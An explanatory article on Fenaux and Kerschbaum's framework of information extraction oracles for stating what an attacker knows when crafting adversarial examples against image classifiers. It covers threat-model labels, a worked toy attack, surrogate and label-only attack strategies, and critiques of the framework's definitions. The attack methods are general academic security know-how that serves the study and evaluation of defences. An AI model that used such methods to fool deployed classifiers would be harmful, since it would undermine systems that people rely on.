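# Information extraction oracles: stating what an adversarial attacker knows

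## Adversarial examples and the trouble with "white-box" and "black-box"

An information extraction oracle is a formal way to state what an attacker can find out about a machine-learning model: the numbers inside it, its answers, the data and procedure that produced it, and whatever protects it. Fenaux and Kerschbaum, of the University of Waterloo, proposed it in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (2024) for attacks on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture a label such as "robin" or "stop sign". Until then, most researchers had described an attacker's knowledge with a few labels, chiefly "white-box" and "black-box". Fenaux and Kerschbaum thought these labels were too loose and the attacks published under them were hard to compare.

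The attacks they had in mind use adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a trained model (the target model) err. Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) counts any input built with that intention, even if it fails to fool the model. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's definition requires success, which conflicts with their later measurements. If only successes count, the success rate of adversarial examples is 100% by definition, as Goodfellow had pointed out, and nobody can use it to compare attacks. Goodfellow's looser definition works because it includes the failures.

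### A classifier with ten inputs

*Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Li, 2018) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A linear classifier takes ten numbers, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability that the input belongs to class 1.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −4 | 5 | 1 |
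| Weight | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Attacker's change | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The original total is −3, which gives class 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e³), or about 5%. Suppose the attacker may change each number by at most 0.5. The attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, so each change adds 0.5 to the total. Ten changes add 5, which brings the total to 2 and the probability to about 88%, so the label flips.

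Half a unit is a substantial change to numbers of this size, but the total shift grows with the number of inputs. With a thousand inputs and weights of the same magnitude, changing each input by 0.005 would add the same 5 points. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers. Modern image classifiers are not linear, but they are vulnerable in much the same way. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph that the network VGG-19 labels a robin with 98% confidence, but mislabels after an attack changes its pixel values by at most 4/255 of their range.

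The toy case also shows why knowledge matters, even when the goal and the 0.5 limit stay the same. The attacker needed the signs of the ten weights. Someone who guessed them would have to get at least nine right to push the total above zero, a chance of 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. An attacker who could submit inputs and see the probability could find the signs with eleven queries: the original input, then each of the ten numbers nudged on its own. If the classifier returned only the label, all eleven replies would be the same, because a single nudge takes the total no higher than −2.5. The attacker would then have to search with larger changes. An attacker with no access to the classifier, but with similar data, could train another ten-weight classifier, copy its signs and hope they match those of the original.

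### Goal, permitted actions, knowledge

Security researchers call a statement of such conditions a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes its usual form, which specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The attacker's goal is usually either untargeted or targeted. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), C(x) is the label that the model gives to input x, y is the true label, and y\* is a wrong label that the attacker has picked in advance. An untargeted attack succeeds if C(x′) ≠ y for the altered input x′, and a targeted attack succeeds only if C(x′) = y\*. Goodfellow illustrates the difference with a face-recognition lock. An intruder gains nothing from being mistaken for just anybody and has to pass for a person with access.

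Capabilities are what the attacker may do. In image research the main restriction is the perturbation budget ε, the maximum distance allowed between the original and the altered input. Distance can be measured in several ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and L0 counts how many numbers changed. By these measures, the alteration in the toy case is 0.5, about 1.58 and 10 respectively. Typical L∞ budgets are 0.3 for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and 8 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, with values from 0 to 255. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly (someone who writes malware needs the altered program to run, and cares little how many bytes changed), but they value the limits for being exact.

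Fenaux and Kerschbaum study the attacker's knowledge. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) defines knowledge as what the attacker has or knows, and capability as what the attacker can alter. These categories overlap when the attacker queries the model, because sending a query is an action and the reply is information. The paper itself lists the model's outputs under both headings.

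### The labels in ordinary use

In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the target model's parameters, the numbers set during training, such as the toy classifier's weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker sends queries and sees only the outputs. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) divides black-box attacks into score-based ones, where the output includes the model's numerical confidence, and decision-based ones, where the output is only the label. "Grey-box" covers anything in between.

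In a transferable attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples against a surrogate model and sends them to the target. Adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, even between models with different architectures (the layout of layers and connections) and different training data. Goodfellow describes two ways to get a surrogate. The attacker can train one on their own data, or query the target and train a model to imitate its replies. Imitation makes examples transfer more often, but it requires queries. The strict sense of "transferable" allows no query to the target before the attack, so only a surrogate trained without querying the target qualifies.

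### Same label, different attackers

Published definitions differ most on "grey-box". *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) uses it as another name for transferable attacks. Guo, Qian and colleagues classify transfer as black-box, and reserve "grey-box" for an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, or who has similar training data. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017), the grey-box attacker knows both the architecture and the parameters, and is unaware only of the defence. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also gives that attacker the training data. In *AESOP* (2026), which is about overloading chains of connected models, the grey-box attacker knows how the models are connected and can query and time each component, but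 doesn't have the parameters.

| "Grey-box" according to | Architecture | Parameters | Training data | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesmi and colleagues | not needed | not needed | not stated | not stated |
| Guo, Qian and colleagues | known, or similar data instead | unknown | similar data, or architecture instead | not stated |
| Guo, Rana and colleagues | known | known | not stated | unknown |
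| *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* | known | known | known | unknown |
| *AESOP* | layout of the chain only | unknown | no access | not stated |

The parameters column matters most. An attacker who has the parameters can directly compute which way to push every pixel, as in the toy case, while one who lacks them has to query, guess or use a surrogate. These definitions use the same word for both kinds of attacker.

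Nearly everyone takes "white-box" to mean that the attacker knows the parameters, but papers disagree about what else the attacker knows. Guo, Qian and colleagues include only the architecture and parameters. Guesmi and colleagues add the training and testing data, and *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026) adds the training process and its configuration. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) includes the defence methods, whereas *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) leaves them out and uses "transparent-box" for an attacker who knows those as well. In *Divided We Fall*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) include the training data in their general definition but replace it with the training procedure when they describe the attacker in their own experiments.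 These additions probably make little difference against an undefended model, because the parameters already give the attacker the gradient, which shows how to change the input, but knowing the defence may matter more when there is one.

The term "black-box" covers attackers who receive different replies from the model. *Security Matters* (2018) notes that in one well-known black-box attack the attacker receives only the class label, while in another the attacker receives part of the confidence scores. In the toy case, the first attacker faces an open-ended search and the second needs eleven queries. Papers also differ on whether a black-box attacker has the training data. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020), the attacker has no access to it, but *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes a family of black-box attacks in which the attacker has some or all of it and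 trains a surrogate on it.

Meymani and Razavi-Far's black-box attacker does not know whether a defence exists. Carlini and colleagues reject that assumption for every threat model, including black-box ones. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography which says that the designer of a system should assume the enemy knows how it works and rely on a small, replaceable secret such as a key.

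The oddest case is MagNet, a defence that surrounds a classifier with extra networks to detect or repair suspicious inputs. Meng and Chen (2017) assume that the attacker always has the classifier and all its parameters, and call the attack black-box if the attacker lacks the defence's parameters. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) takes this to mean that the attacker is completely unaware of the defence. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) call that same attacker grey-box.

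Even "no-box", a later term for attacks without queries, has more than one meaning. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* assumes that the attacker also lacks the training data and any large dataset like it. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) assumes that the attacker has a dataset similar to the target's and knows the class of models to which the target belongs.

### What the confusion costs

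An attack's success rate is meaningful only relative to a threat model, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out, and rates from different threat models can't be compared. If one black-box attack fools a model 90% of the time and another 70%, the gap may come from a better algorithm or from confidence scores that only one attacker could see. Stating what each attacker knows more clearly would not settle every such case, because attacks also differ in how much they may change the image. When Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared transferable attacks from four papers, one paper allowed changes of 10/256 to each pixel value, the second allowed 8/256, the third let the attacker completely rewrite 1,024 pixels, and the fourth gave no budget.

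Some authors do specify what they mean by the label, as Goodfellow asked in 2018. *Baiting AI* (2026), on attacks against industrial control systems, does so in detail. Its grey-box attacker knows which families of detector are in place but not their weights or thresholds, has recordings from a related plant, and sees at most one noisy alarm bit per second. This is enough detail to repeat the experiment, but not to rank this attacker against the one in *AESOP*, who can time every component and sees no alarm, because each paper describes its attacker in its own terms.

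Testing only against an attacker who knows everything does not remove the need to state what an attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues recommend such testing because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with partial knowledge. This is true for the best possible attack, but an experiment tries only particular attacks. Goodfellow describes defences that spoil the gradient, so that gradient-based white-box attacks fail but adversarial examples made on another model still succeed. The recommendation also assumes that a "white-box" attacker knows the defence, which is not part of every definition. Nor does it help readers interpret attack papers, many of which now study attackers with limited access.

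What counts as breaking a defence also depends on the labels. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack refutes a defence only if it stays within the threat model that the defence's authors declared. Suppose they claim robustness to "black-box attacks", and someone defeats the defence with a surrogate trained on the defender's own training data. *Beware the Black-Box* counts this as a black-box attack, which makes the claim false, but *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* does not, because it denies a black-box attacker the training data. If a claim can be saved from any result by changing the definition, it gives users of the defence no assurance.

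Published figures can be misread in the same way. Meng and Chen report that MagNet's accuracy on one strong attack rose from 0 in the white-box setting to 80% in the grey-box setting. Their grey-box attacker had all the classifier's parameters and could not predict only which of several repair networks MagNet would pick at random. A reader using Guo, Qian and colleagues' definition would assume the attacker lacked those parameters, and so would underrate the result. Readers could also overrate a defence, as with the figures from Guo, Rana and colleagues. They reported that their best defences, which transform an image before classifying it, stopped 60% of grey-box and 90% of black-box attacks. Their grey-box attacker did not know that any transformation took place, and their black-box attacker computed the images on a network trained without transformations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False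 Sense of Security* (2018) then took the transformations into account and found a way past each of them.

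## What an information extraction oracle is

Fenaux and Kerschbaum borrowed the idea of an oracle from cryptography, where it is used to state what an attacker can find out. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026), a tutorial on electronic voting, describes an oracle as a black box that answers questions of a certain kind. An encryption oracle, for example, returns an encrypted version of any message the attacker submits, but never reveals the key. The attacker can send as many messages as they like and keep all the replies.

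Whether an encryption scheme is secure depends on which oracles the attacker has. In the basic test, the attacker chooses two messages, a referee encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker has to say which one it was. The scheme passes if no efficient attacker can be right noticeably more than half the time. Suppose the scheme always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. An attacker who sees only the referee's ciphertext may be unable to do better than guess, but one with an encryption oracle can encrypt both messages and see which result matches the referee's ciphertext.

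ElGamal, the scheme behind the Helios voting system, avoids this by adding fresh randomness each time. It should pass the test if a problem about exponents is as hard as cryptographers believe. But it fails if the attacker also has a decryption oracle, even one that won't decrypt the referee's own ciphertext. In Keeler and Smyth's small-number example, a vote for candidate 2 becomes the pair (10, 12) and a vote for candidate 1 becomes (20, 11). Multiplying the pairs and keeping the remainders after division by 23 gives (16, 17), which is a valid encryption of the sum, 3. To read (10, 12), an attacker can therefore encrypt a 1, multiply, and submit (16, 17) for decryption, which the rules allow because it is a different ciphertext. The oracle returns 3, and the attacker subtracts 1 to learn that the vote was for candidate 2.

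Cryptographers state in a security claim which oracles the attacker has. A scheme can be secure "under chosen-plaintext attack", where the attacker can have messages of their choice encrypted, or "under chosen-ciphertext attack", where the attacker can also have ciphertexts decrypted. Another version, in which the attacker must submit all the ciphertexts in one batch, suits the study of elections, where the authority decrypts all the ballots together.

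### Where the framework comes from

Fenaux (2024) first set out the machine-learning version in *Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, a master's thesis supervised by Kerschbaum. The University of Waterloo issued the thesis on 22 January 2024 and lists its peer-review status as "Unreviewed". The preprint, *SoK*, followed on 22 February. In its abstract, the thesis claims to "solve" the problem of hard-to-compare threat models for image classifiers, while *SoK* claims only to provide a framework.

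No peer-reviewed version seems to have followed that year. The bibliography page *Lucas Fenaux*, with entries from 2021 to 2024, lists the work only as a preprint, although it lists 2024 conference versions of two of Fenaux's other papers. The apparent lack of peer review matters to anyone who wants to use the definitions, because they contain several small errors that a referee would probably have caught.

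### The definition

Definition 6 of *SoK* describes an information extraction oracle as a function O: {0,1}\* → {0,1}\*, and more precisely as a "stateful oracle machine" that takes a query and returns information in binary. {0,1}\* is the set of all finite strings of zeros and ones. Computers store images, model parameters and program code as such strings, so the definition covers almost anything an attacker could learn. Fenaux and Kerschbaum made the definition broad on purpose. They thought information was too difficult to measure, so they settled for a uniform way of writing down which information each party has.

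Some related work uses the word "oracle" more narrowly. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), which is about copying a model by querying it, the oracle is the target model. An information extraction oracle can be the target model's query interface, a dataset, or a description of a defence.

It also differs from an encryption oracle, which uses the key but never reveals it, because an information extraction oracle may return the secret itself. For example, the oracle for model parameters returns all of them in reply to any valid query, so the attacker needs to query it only once.

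"Stateful" means that the oracle can have a memory, which the framework uses to track query budgets. If an attacker may send 1,000 images to a model, the oracle starts with k = 1,000 queries left and lowers k by one after each image until it reaches 0. The attacker can read k at any time through a separate function, State, which returns the oracle's memory as a set of real numbers, or the empty set if the oracle has no memory.

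Two details need fixing before anyone could program this. A function from bit strings to bit strings always gives the same answer to the same query, but an oracle with a budget must stop answering even a repeated image once the budget runs out. Strictly, then, the machine has to take a query and a state and return an answer and a new state. The definitions also don't specify the output for a query sent when k is 0. The obvious choice is an empty list, which the oracles return for anything that isn't an image.

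An oracle's memory could hold something other than a budget. The attacker in *Baiting AI* sees at most one noisy alarm bit per second, so it would need an oracle that stores the time of its last answer. *SoK* has no such oracle, but Definition 6 would allow one.

### The catalogue

*SoK* lists thirteen oracles in four categories: model, data, training and defence. Formally, each oracle returns the query along with the information, but the table leaves the query out.

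| Category | Oracle | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|---|
| Model | O_M | The model's parameters |
| Model | O_S | The model's score for every class, for each image sent |
| Model | O_L | The predicted class only, for each image sent |
| Model | O_A | The exact architecture |
| Model | O_SPA | A set of possible architectures that includes the real one |
| Data | O_D | The training data |
| Data | O_D′ | Other data from the same distribution as the training data |
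| Data | O_E | Data from a different distribution |
| Training | O_Train | The exact training function |
| Training | O_Ti | A set of training functions that share a known property with the real one |
| Defence | O_FA | The defence algorithm and its parameters (full awareness) |
| Defence | O_PA | The defence algorithm and a set of candidate parameters (partial awareness) |
| Defence | O_SPD | A set of candidate algorithms and a set of candidate parameters |

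Only O_S and O_L have a state, the number of queries left. The others give the same reply every time.

The training function is the algorithm the defender used to produce the model, including its settings. An attacker may know it exactly or know only some property of it, such as that it uses cross-entropy loss, a common measure of how wrong a model's predictions are. The framework expresses that partial knowledge as the set of all training functions that use cross-entropy loss. An oracle can't list every function in this infinite set, but it can return a short description that identifies the set. O_Ti is therefore a template that gives a different oracle for each property an attacker might know.

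Some oracles give the attacker a set of candidates that always includes the real one. An attacker with O_SPA, for example, knows that the target has one of several architectures, but not which. The oracle therefore cannot represent an attacker whose candidates are all wrong. For O_SPD, the printed table requires one of the candidate parameters to equal the defence algorithm, but this is surely an error for the defence's real parameters.

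*SoK* also divides information by source into what the defender used, presumably things like the training data and the training function; what the defender generated, such as the model's parameters; and what is publicly accessible, such as open datasets and pre-trained models. This division is less tidy than the four categories. A defender who trains on a public dataset has used information that is also public, and photographs that an attacker took privately fit none of the three groups, although Fenaux and Kerschbaum want the oracles to cover whatever outside knowledge the attacker has.

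Fenaux and Kerschbaum built the four categories from all the threat models they found in the literature on image classifiers, and they write that the categories together can reconstruct any threat model. That is probably too strong even within the field. The black-box attackers in *Beware the Black-Box* may have only part of the training data, but O_D returns all of it. The catalogue also has no oracle for a pre-trained model, which is often what an attacker downloads. *SoK* uses training information combined with data as a stand-in, which assumes the attacker knows how the model was made, when they may know only how to run it. Computing power is missing too, though Fenaux and Kerschbaum elsewhere include access to computing resources in what an attacker knows. An author can fill these gaps in the catalogue by defining another oracle, as long as they say what it returns.

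### The distinguisher

A list of oracles leaves open what kind of image the attacker may submit. Gilmer and colleagues had earlier described five situations. In the strictest, people must be unable to see any change to the image. In the second, the change may be visible but must preserve the content. In the third, the image need only look unsuspicious. In the fourth, it must carry certain content, and in the fifth, there are no restrictions.

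Fenaux and Kerschbaum describe all five situations with one object from cryptography, the distinguisher, a function D that takes an image and outputs 1 if it seems adversarial and 0 if it seems ordinary. Each situation has its own D. Ideally D would match a person's judgment, but nobody has a formula for human perception, so researchers use approximations such as the perturbation budget. With a budget of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, D outputs 0 as long as no pixel value has changed by more than 8.

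The paper tries to say when an image counts as indistinguishable. It takes the share of adversarial images that D flags, subtracts the share of ordinary images that D flags, and ignores the sign:

ζ = | Pr[D(x) = 1 for adversarial x] − Pr[D(x) = 1 for ordinary x] |

If D flags 30% of adversarial images and 2% of ordinary ones, ζ is 0.28. Perfect indistinguishability requires ζ = 0, which Fenaux and Kerschbaum admit is too strict. Their weaker condition, "stealth", requires ζ to shrink at least as fast as log(n)/n, where n is the total number of adversarial and ordinary images.

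It is hard to see how anyone could apply this condition. It is supposed to classify a single image, but ζ describes two whole collections. Also, n is constant for images of a fixed size, so ζ cannot shrink as n changes. The rest of the framework needs neither condition, only D.

### The adversarial example game

*SoK* combines the oracles and the distinguisher in a game between an attacker and a defender, modelled on the security games used in cryptography. The attacker supplies a set of oracles, O, and an attack algorithm, AdvGen. The defender supplies a training function, a distinguisher and a procedure for classifying images. The game then runs as follows.

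1. The defender trains the target model M.
2. The attacker obtains D′, their own copy of the distinguisher.
3. The attacker runs AdvGen, which may consult any oracle in O, and gets a candidate image x′ with its true label.
4. The attacker checks the candidate with D′. If it looks adversarial, the attacker goes back to step 3 and tries again. An attacker who runs out of new candidates loses.
5. The attacker sends the defender one image that has passed the check. The defender applies D and rejects the image if it looks adversarial, in which case the attacker loses.
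6. If the image passes, the defender classifies it and returns the label r. The attacker wins if r differs from the true label y or, in a targeted attack, if r is the target label.

(The printed loop puts each candidate on a list of past candidates before checking whether it is already there, so it can't work quite as written, but the intention is clear enough.)

Two further oracles provide what the attacker needs to take part. One is the input oracle, O_X, which provides the task. Its first setting specifies whether the attack is "grounded", meaning that it starts from an existing image, and its second specifies whether it is targeted. For example, the intruder at the face-recognition lock has a grounded, targeted task if they start from a photograph of themselves. O_X then returns the photograph, its true label and, as the target, the identity of someone with access. For a grounded, untargeted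 attack, it returns only the image and the true label. If the attack is neither grounded nor targeted, it returns nothing, and the true label comes only from AdvGen. The attacker therefore chooses that label, so an experimenter would want to check it independently.

The distinguisher oracle, O_Dist, returns D′. By default D′ is identical to D, so the attacker knows exactly which images will get through. D′ can also be an approximation of D. If the attacker believes that pixel values may change by up to 8 and the defender allows only 4, a change of 6 will pass the attacker's check and fail the defender's. If the attacker believes the limit is 4 and the defender allows 8, the defender rejects nothing, but the attacker misses out on larger changes that would have made the attack easier.

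The game gives the two copies, D′ and D, different information, and the paper doesn't explain why. D′ receives the candidate image and can consult the input oracle, so it can compare the candidate with the original. D receives only the submitted image, so it can't check a perturbation budget, which limits the distance between two images. Defenders outside the laboratory are usually in the same position as D, since a service that receives an altered photograph has no original to compare it with. The experimenter can therefore enforce a budget of 8, but a defender without the original can't use it to detect altered images.

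An attacker with O_L can send a thousand altered images to the model before submitting the final one. In the game, none of these trial queries passes through D. They also bypass any defence that processes an image before classification, because O_L returns the bare model's answer, while the defender's procedure in step 6 includes such defences. An attacker on a real service would normally have to send every query through the defences and the detector, and would see the defended answers and risk detection each time. The two settings differ only if the model has a defence or a detector. When the model is defended, experimenters should say which answers the oracle returns.

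The adversarial example game also supports a narrower conclusion than a security claim in cryptography. A cryptographer who calls a scheme secure claims that every efficient attacker with the named oracles will fail. The adversarial example game takes one attack algorithm as input, and its average result over many images is that algorithm's success rate. We learn little from a low rate about an attacker who uses the same oracles better.

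### A label-only attacker, written out

Suppose a company offers a service that names the bird in a photograph. It returns only the species and allows each user 1,000 queries. An attacker has a photograph of a robin and wants the service to call it anything else, and may change each pixel value by at most 8. The attacker has also downloaded a public collection of labelled bird photographs. A paper might call this "a black-box attack with auxiliary data". As a set of oracles it is

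O = {O_L, O_E, O_X, O_Dist}, with k = 1,000 in O_L.

O_X returns the robin photograph and the label "robin". O_Dist returns the rule about 8 units, O_E returns the public collection, and O_L returns one species name per query. The attacker has no oracle for the scores, the parameters, the architecture, the training function or the defence.

An attacker with this set could send 800 of the public photographs to the service, record the species it names, and train a surrogate model on the answers, leaving 200 queries. The attacker computes altered robins on the surrogate, whose parameters are all available, uses the remaining queries to check whether they also fool the service, and then submits the first one that does and that satisfies D′. Another attacker might ignore the public collection and use all 1,000 queries on variations of the robin. The two attackers have the same oracles and differ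 only in AdvGen, so if one succeeds more often against the same model, the difference is due to the algorithm. The old labels made this kind of comparison difficult.

Writing out the set also raises questions that the phrase "auxiliary data" leaves open. The surrogate needs an architecture and a training procedure. If the attacker chooses these independently, the set doesn't change, but if the attacker copies the company's choices, the set must also include O_A and O_Train. The budget must also specify whether the final submission counts as a query. The submission doesn't pass through O_L, so an attacker with 1,000 queries would send the company 1,001 images.

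The public collection is the hardest part to classify. O_E is right only if the collection comes from a different distribution than the company's training data. If the company trained on similar photographs, the entry should be O_D′, and if it trained on this very collection, O_D. Often neither the attacker nor an outside reader can tell. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* describes an attacker who uses part of a public set of 1.3 million images against a model trained on a billion proprietary ones. Whether these come from "the same distribution" is a matter of judgement. That attacker also uses the images without labels, whereas all three data oracles in the catalogue return labeled images, so an author would have to adapt an entry to describe this case.

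## How the oracles are ordered

In Definition 8 of *SoK*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum introduce a relation between oracles, called domination, to compare how much attackers know. O₁ dominates O₂, written O₂ ⊏ O₁, if O₁ is at least as informative as O₂. The order is partial. For example, it does not rank an attacker who sees the model's scores against one who knows its architecture.

### Definition 8, case by case

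Definition 8 compares two oracles' answers to the same query. It distinguishes unordered sets, ordered lists and "elements", meaning anything that is not a set. In the table below, x is the answer from O₁ and y is the answer from O₂. O₁ dominates O₂ if the condition holds for every image the attacker might send. ResNet-50, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 are well-known architectures.

| Case | x | y | Condition | Example |
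|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | set | set | x ⊂ y | x = {ResNet-50, VGG-16}; y = {ResNet-50, VGG-16, DenseNet-121} |
| 1(b) | element | set | x ∈ y | x = ResNet-50; y = {ResNet-50, VGG-16} |
| 1(c) | element or set | element | an efficient function f gives f(x) = y | x = scores of 0.7 for robin, 0.2 for sparrow, 0.1 for finch; y = robin |
| 2(a) | list | element or set | at least one item of x dominates y | x = [ResNet-50, training data]; y = {ResNet-50, VGG-16} |
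| 2(b) | element or set | list | x dominates every item of y | x = the same scores; y = [robin, 0.7] |
| 2(c) | list | list | for every item of y, some item of x dominates it | x = [the same scores, ResNet-50]; y = [robin, {ResNet-50, VGG-16}] |

Cases 1(a) and 1(b) treat a set as candidates, one of which is the truth. An attacker with fewer candidates knows more, so the smaller set dominates. In case 1(c), "efficient" means probabilistic polynomial-time, so the function may use randomness, and its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The list cases compare lists item by item, using the first three cases.

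If ⊂ means a strictly smaller set, an oracle that returns a set does not dominate itself, but an oracle that returns an element does, because f can copy its input. Reading ⊂ as "contained in or equal to" removes the mismatch.

### Combining oracles

An attacker may have two oracles, neither of which dominates the other. Definition 9 merges them into one that returns both answers as a list:

O_A&B(x) = [O_A(x), O_B(x)]

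The combination dominates each of its parts, by case 2(a) or 2(c). Neither part dominates the combination, because it would then also dominate the other part. If one oracle already dominates the other, the definition doesn't apply and isn't needed, because the weaker oracle would add nothing.

*SoK* draws the resulting order as Hasse diagrams, one for each category of information. A Hasse diagram puts stronger items above weaker ones and joins two of them with a line if nothing lies in between. For model information, the five oracles and their combinations give nine positions. O_M, the oracle for the parameters, is at the top. The other eight fit into a grid:

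| | No architecture | Possible architectures | Exact architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores** | O_S | O_S&SPA | O_S&A |
| **Labels** | O_L | O_L&SPA | O_L&A |
| **No queries** | | O_SPA | O_A |

Each oracle dominates those below it, to its left, or both. O_S&A is in the top right corner, so it dominates every other oracle in the grid, and O_M dominates O_S&A. Two oracles are incomparable if one is higher and the other is further right. For instance, an attacker with labels and the exact architecture ranks neither above nor below one with scores and a few possible architectures.

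### The three lemmas behind the diagram

Theorem 1 states that this diagram is correct. Most of its proof follows from the rules for lists, and three lemmas supply the rest. Each lemma states that one oracle dominates another and that the reverse is false.

By Lemma 1, the parameters dominate the combination of scores and architecture. The converting function receives the parameters and the image, rebuilds the model, runs it on the image, and returns the scores and the architecture. This assumes that the architecture can be read from the parameters, which may not be possible if they are a bare file of numbers. If the weaker attacker has only k queries, the function also simulates the counter and returns empty scores once k reaches 0.

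The proof of the reverse starts with an attacker who has the architecture and can see the scores for any image. If the model is linear, enough queries give a system of equations that the attacker can solve for the parameters. If it is non-linear, infinitely many sets of parameters may fit any finite number of scores, so the attacker can't always be certain which set is right. Fenaux and Kerschbaum acknowledge that attackers can still approximate the parameters from queries.

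That argument has a small gap because computers store parameters with limited precision, which makes the number of possible settings finite. A different argument closes it. Swapping two units in the same hidden layer, together with all their connections, changes the list of parameters but not the architecture or the scores on any image. An attacker therefore cannot determine from any number of queries which list the defender has, and the lemma holds. The difference matters little to the attacker, since both lists work equally well for computing adversarial examples.

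By Lemma 2, scores dominate labels. A function can convert scores to a label by picking the class with the highest score. The reverse is not true, because different scores can produce the same label. The proof uses two models that differ only in their scores for one image x\*, which both give the same label. Suppose one model gives "robin" 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5, with every other class lower. A function that receives only "robin" and x\* can't return the right scores for both. In a real network, halving the last layer's weights and offsets halves all the raw scores but changes no labels. Even an attacker who asked for the label of every possible image could not distinguish the original from the halved version.

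This lemma also assumes that the two attackers have the same query budget. The converting function uses one score query for each label query, so an attacker with ten score queries can't imitate one with a million label queries. Each row of the grid should therefore specify its budget.

By Lemma 3, knowing the exact architecture dominates knowing a set of possible ones, which is case 1(b). The reverse would require a function that picks the right architecture from the set every time. The set has at least two members, and *SoK* assumes that the position of the right one is random, so the function can only guess. With four candidates, it would be right a quarter of the time.

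### Data, training and defence

The other three diagrams have shorter proofs. None of the three data oracles dominates another, so their diagram contains the three oracles, their three pairs and the combination of all three. Theorem 2 states that this order is correct, and its one-sentence proof is that the order follows from the definitions.

Theorem 3 covers training information. The exact training function dominates any set of functions that contains it, and a more specific property dominates a more general one, so "cross-entropy loss and the Adam optimiser" dominates "cross-entropy loss". (Adam is a common method for adjusting parameters during training.) According to the theorem, no set dominates the exact function, again because the attacker would have to guess. This last claim fails when a property is so specific that only one training function has it, since the attacker then has nothing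 to guess, but the proof doesn't address this case.

Under Theorem 4, full awareness of a defence dominates partial awareness, which dominates a set of possible defences. The proof of the second step relies on the defence's real parameters being among the candidates, but an attacker with partial awareness receives only a set of candidate parameters. Case 1(a) applies instead, and it requires the other attacker's set to contain every candidate in the better-informed attacker's set. If one attacker has narrowed a defence setting down to {3, 5} and the other to {5, 7}, neither set contains the other and the step fails. The printed table uses the same symbols for both sets, so Fenaux and Kerschbaum probably meant the sets to be identical, in which case the ordering holds.

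### Why domination matters

If O₁ dominates O₂ through a converting function f, an attacker with O₁ can run any attack written for O₂. Whenever the attack queries O₂, the attacker sends the query to O₁ instead, applies f to the answer and returns the result to the attack. The attack receives the same answers it would have got from O₂, so it produces the same images and fools the model equally often.

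Replacing an oracle with one that dominates it therefore can't make the best possible attack worse. Let S\*(O) be the highest success rate that any attack can reach with oracle O. If O₁ dominates O₂, then S\*(O₂) ≤ S\*(O₁), provided the attacker has time to compute f. This kind of argument is common in cryptography, where a party who can simulate some information gains nothing by receiving it.

Results therefore carry over from one position to another. If a label-only attack breaks a model, the model is also insecure against attackers in six other positions, including those with scores and those with parameters, as long as they have at least the same query budget. The attack doesn't settle whether the model is secure in the two positions without queries. A proof that no efficient attack succeeds even with the parameters would show that the model is secure in all nine positions.

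This ordering does not predict which published attack will do better. S\* describes the best attack anyone could write, whereas a paper reports the results of a particular attack. An oracle higher in the order gives the attacker more information, but an algorithm may ignore most of it, so a good label-only attack can beat a mediocre one that sees the scores.

### Problems with the printed definition

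*SoK* does not discuss the following problems. They come from applying Definition 8, as printed, to the oracles in its own catalogue.

Definition 8 requires f to work for every image, but not for every model. For the ten-weight classifier from the start, f can ignore its input and print −1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1. This function is fast and always right for that classifier, so the label oracle dominates the parameter oracle, which is absurd. The same trick works for a network of any size, because f can contain the whole network. Every oracle returns the query with its answer, so f can also run the network on the query and return the scores. Any oracle would then dominate any other whose information is a single element, such as the parameters, the scores or the exact architecture. Candidate sets avoid this problem only because cases 1(a) and 1(b) test whether one answer is contained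 in the other, and don't involve a function.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum clearly meant something stricter. Their proof of Lemma 2 requires one function to work for two models, which makes sense only if someone has to fix f before knowing which model is the target. The definition should include this requirement.

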